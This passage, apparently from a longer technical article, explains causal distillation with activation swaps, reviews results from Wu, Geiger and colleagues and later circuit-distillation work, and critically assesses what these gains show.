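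Another test compares training on edited images with training on swapped activations. Each image has four handwritten digits, and the top left one determines which of the others is the answer. The training images leave out certain digits in certain positions, and the test images include those combinations. The network scored 0% after ordinary training, 90.9% after training on edited images and 93.9% after training with swaps. Geiger and colleagues reached 93.9% only by copying activations from one position to another. When they swapped within the same position, the network scored 0.09%. It seems to have needed practice with digits in unfamiliar positions, which the edited images also provided.

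### One step of causal distillation

In *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021) replaced the program with a teacher. Nobody then has to know what the activations mean, or what the right answer is after a swap, because the teacher's output is the target. The teacher was BERT with 12 layers, and the students had six or three. All of them fill in missing words. One training step goes as follows:

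1. Draw two texts at random, a base such as "I ate some ___" and a source such as "The water ___ solid".
2. Choose one student layer and 30% of the word positions.
3. Run both models on the source and save their activations at those positions, from the chosen student layer and from the teacher layers aligned with it.
4. Run both models on the base, overwriting the matching activations with the saved ones.
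5. Adjust the student so that its probabilities for the missing word move towards the teacher's.

In the paper's illustration, the teacher then fills the blank with "pizza" and the student fills it with "salad", so the update pushes the student towards "pizza".

Let $b$ be the base, $s$ the source, $N$ the chosen student activations and $\Pi(N)$ the teacher activations aligned with them. If $S_{N\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the student's output on $b$ after the swap, and $T$ stands for the teacher, the loss is

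$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{CE}\big(S_{N\leftarrow s}(b),\; T_{\Pi(N)\leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy with soft labels. Wu and colleagues add it, with equal weight, to the three losses of their baseline. Those reward the student for predicting the missing word, matching the teacher's soft labels, and having last-layer activations similar to the teacher's. The student also computed the activations it copied from the source, so the swap loss trains the layers that produced them.

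The researchers chose the alignment $\Pi$ by hand and tried three versions. The *full* alignment pairs every student layer with its own block of teacher layers, with two layers per block for the six-layer student. The *middle* alignment pairs one layer halfway up the student with one halfway up the teacher. The *late* alignment pairs the student's first two layers with two near the end of the teacher.

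### Perplexity, GLUE and SQuAD

The table shows the six-layer students. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. GLUE averages eight tests of language understanding. The student in the last row was also trained with a loss that compares last-layer activations after the swap.

| Training | Perplexity | GLUE | SQuAD, exact match | SQuAD, F1 |
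|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | 15.69 | 75.80 | 70.23 | 79.99 |
| Swaps, middle | 14.32 | 76.71 | 71.93 | 81.32 |
| Swaps, late | 14.93 | 76.80 | 71.47 | 81.01 |
| Swaps, full | 13.59 | 76.67 | 71.96 | 81.33 |
| Swaps, full, with the further loss | 13.45 | 77.14 | 71.94 | 81.35 |

Swaps improved every measure. The paper's headline gains of 2.46% on SQuAD and 1.77% on GLUE are relative, and amount to 1.7 and 1.3 points. All eight GLUE tasks improved in the best version, though nearly half of the total came from CoLA, the grammar test. The three-layer student gained about 2 points of F1 on SQuAD. (Its baseline exact match, printed as 26.04, repeats a perplexity from the next row and must be a misprint.)

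Wu and colleagues also report that their method keeps 97% of the original DistilBERT's GLUE score with the same number of layers and 97% less training text. But standard distillation on the same small amount of text already keeps 95%. On SQuAD, the original DistilBERT scores 77.7% exact match, so the extra text improved the score far more than the swaps did.

It isn't clear that the gains come from copying the teacher's steps. The late alignment oddly requires the student to do by its second layer what the teacher does near the end, yet it works almost as well as the full alignment on GLUE and SQuAD. Each step with swaps also adds extra runs of the student and an extra loss, and the paper has no baseline with comparable extra training. It also doesn't report how often the student and teacher respond alike to new swaps, which would test this directly. All the swaps took place while the student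 was learning to fill in words. The researchers then trained it on SQuAD questions in the ordinary way and tested it on questions from the same dataset.

### What matching outputs can miss

The case for swaps is stronger in principle than these results suggest, because students trained on outputs can lose their teacher's methods. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, which has half as many layers and was trained partly on GPT-2's soft labels. One task used sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone. GPT-2 ranks "Mary" above "John" in 94.8% of cases. The student does so in only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing, perhaps because it ranks the name that appears twice higher. On another task, where an event's end year must come after its start year, the student puts 88% as much probability on valid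 years as GPT-2 does. It makes a comparison in its fifth layer that GPT-2 makes in its tenth. Overall perplexity does not show which method survived.

In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) found similar changes in three teacher–student pairs. The students merged some of the teacher's components, dropped others and relied more heavily on those that remained. A loss on outputs allows these changes as long as the student's outputs stay close to the teacher's on the training text, but a swap loss penalises any that alter how the student responds to a swap.

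That is closer to "learning the underlying logic" than anything a text edit can enforce, but the logic is the teacher's, including its shortcuts. The swapped activations also may not correspond to any concept. In the addition example, the experimenter targets a particular sum, whereas causal distillation swaps everything the model has stored at a random 30% of the positions.

A program that searches for the alignment can find a match even if the network doesn't use the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible alignment can match any network to any algorithm. In their experiments, language models with random weights reached 100% agreement under swaps on the Mary-and-John task, even though they can't do the task. Agreement is therefore informative only if the alignment is simple or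 fixed in advance, as Wu and colleagues' was.

Swaps can also put a model in a state that no real input produces, as in the two-unit network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that this is common across many kinds of intervention. A student may then use some of its limited capacity to imitate the teacher in states that neither will reach in practice. The method also needs the teacher's activations, so the teacher can't be a commercial model that returns only text.

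### Newer models

Recent work on larger models has the same aim but uses a different training signal. In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) take attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between words) already known to matter for a task and pair each one in the student with one in an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher. They then add a loss that makes paired heads represent the same inputs similarly. One task is to track which object is in which box, and another, "Beliefs" in the table, tests what story characters believe. The table shows accuracy for a student with 3 billion parameters.

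| Training | Boxes | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Soft labels | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Matched heads | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Randomly matched heads | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Teacher | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The alignment matters here, since training on random pairs left the student worse than no training did. But the pairing rule is crude. It matches heads whose removal leaves the two models with the same accuracy, so a student head that does nothing could be paired with a teacher head whose removal lowers accuracy on the box task by 13 points.

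Wadhwa and colleagues also swapped activations in a 1-billion-parameter student after training and measured each attention head's effect on the answer, a check missing from causal distillation. The correlation between these effects and those of the paired teacher heads rose from 0.18 to 0.55, compared with 0.27 after training on the teacher's answers alone.

*OPMD* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) inserts the teacher's activations into the student. A small translating network first learns to convert them into a form that improves the student's output. The student then learns to produce the converted activations by itself, on its own responses. Translating the activations only to resemble the student's could badly disrupt its answers. On 40 competition maths problems, sampled 16 times each, the students in three Qwen teacher-student pairs scored 2.7 to 7.0 points higher than with on-policy distillation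 on outputs. Both methods used the same number of student updates, but this comparison leaves out the training of the translating network.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) applies the idea to a single model that learns to report one of its own internal signals. Training replaces the signal with a random value and makes that value the correct answer, so the model can't answer reliably by guessing the signal from the text.

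None of these methods trains a student on matched swaps, and higher scores on maths or boxes don't show that a student responds better when the facts change. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) tested whether students do. Its students assign diagnosis codes to hospital records, and an extra loss teaches them to attend to the same parts of the text as the teacher when choosing a code. To find which attention heads determined the choice, Saha Roy copied the activations of a student's 40 most influential heads from one patient's record into its run on another's. With the extra loss, this restored 77% of the original preference between similar codes in a 3-billion-parameter student, compared with 48% after ordinary distillation on rationales. The extra loss did not make the codes more accurate. It also did not detectably improve how students responded to 33 cases where the evidence in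 the record had been reversed, though a test that small could easily miss a modest improvement.
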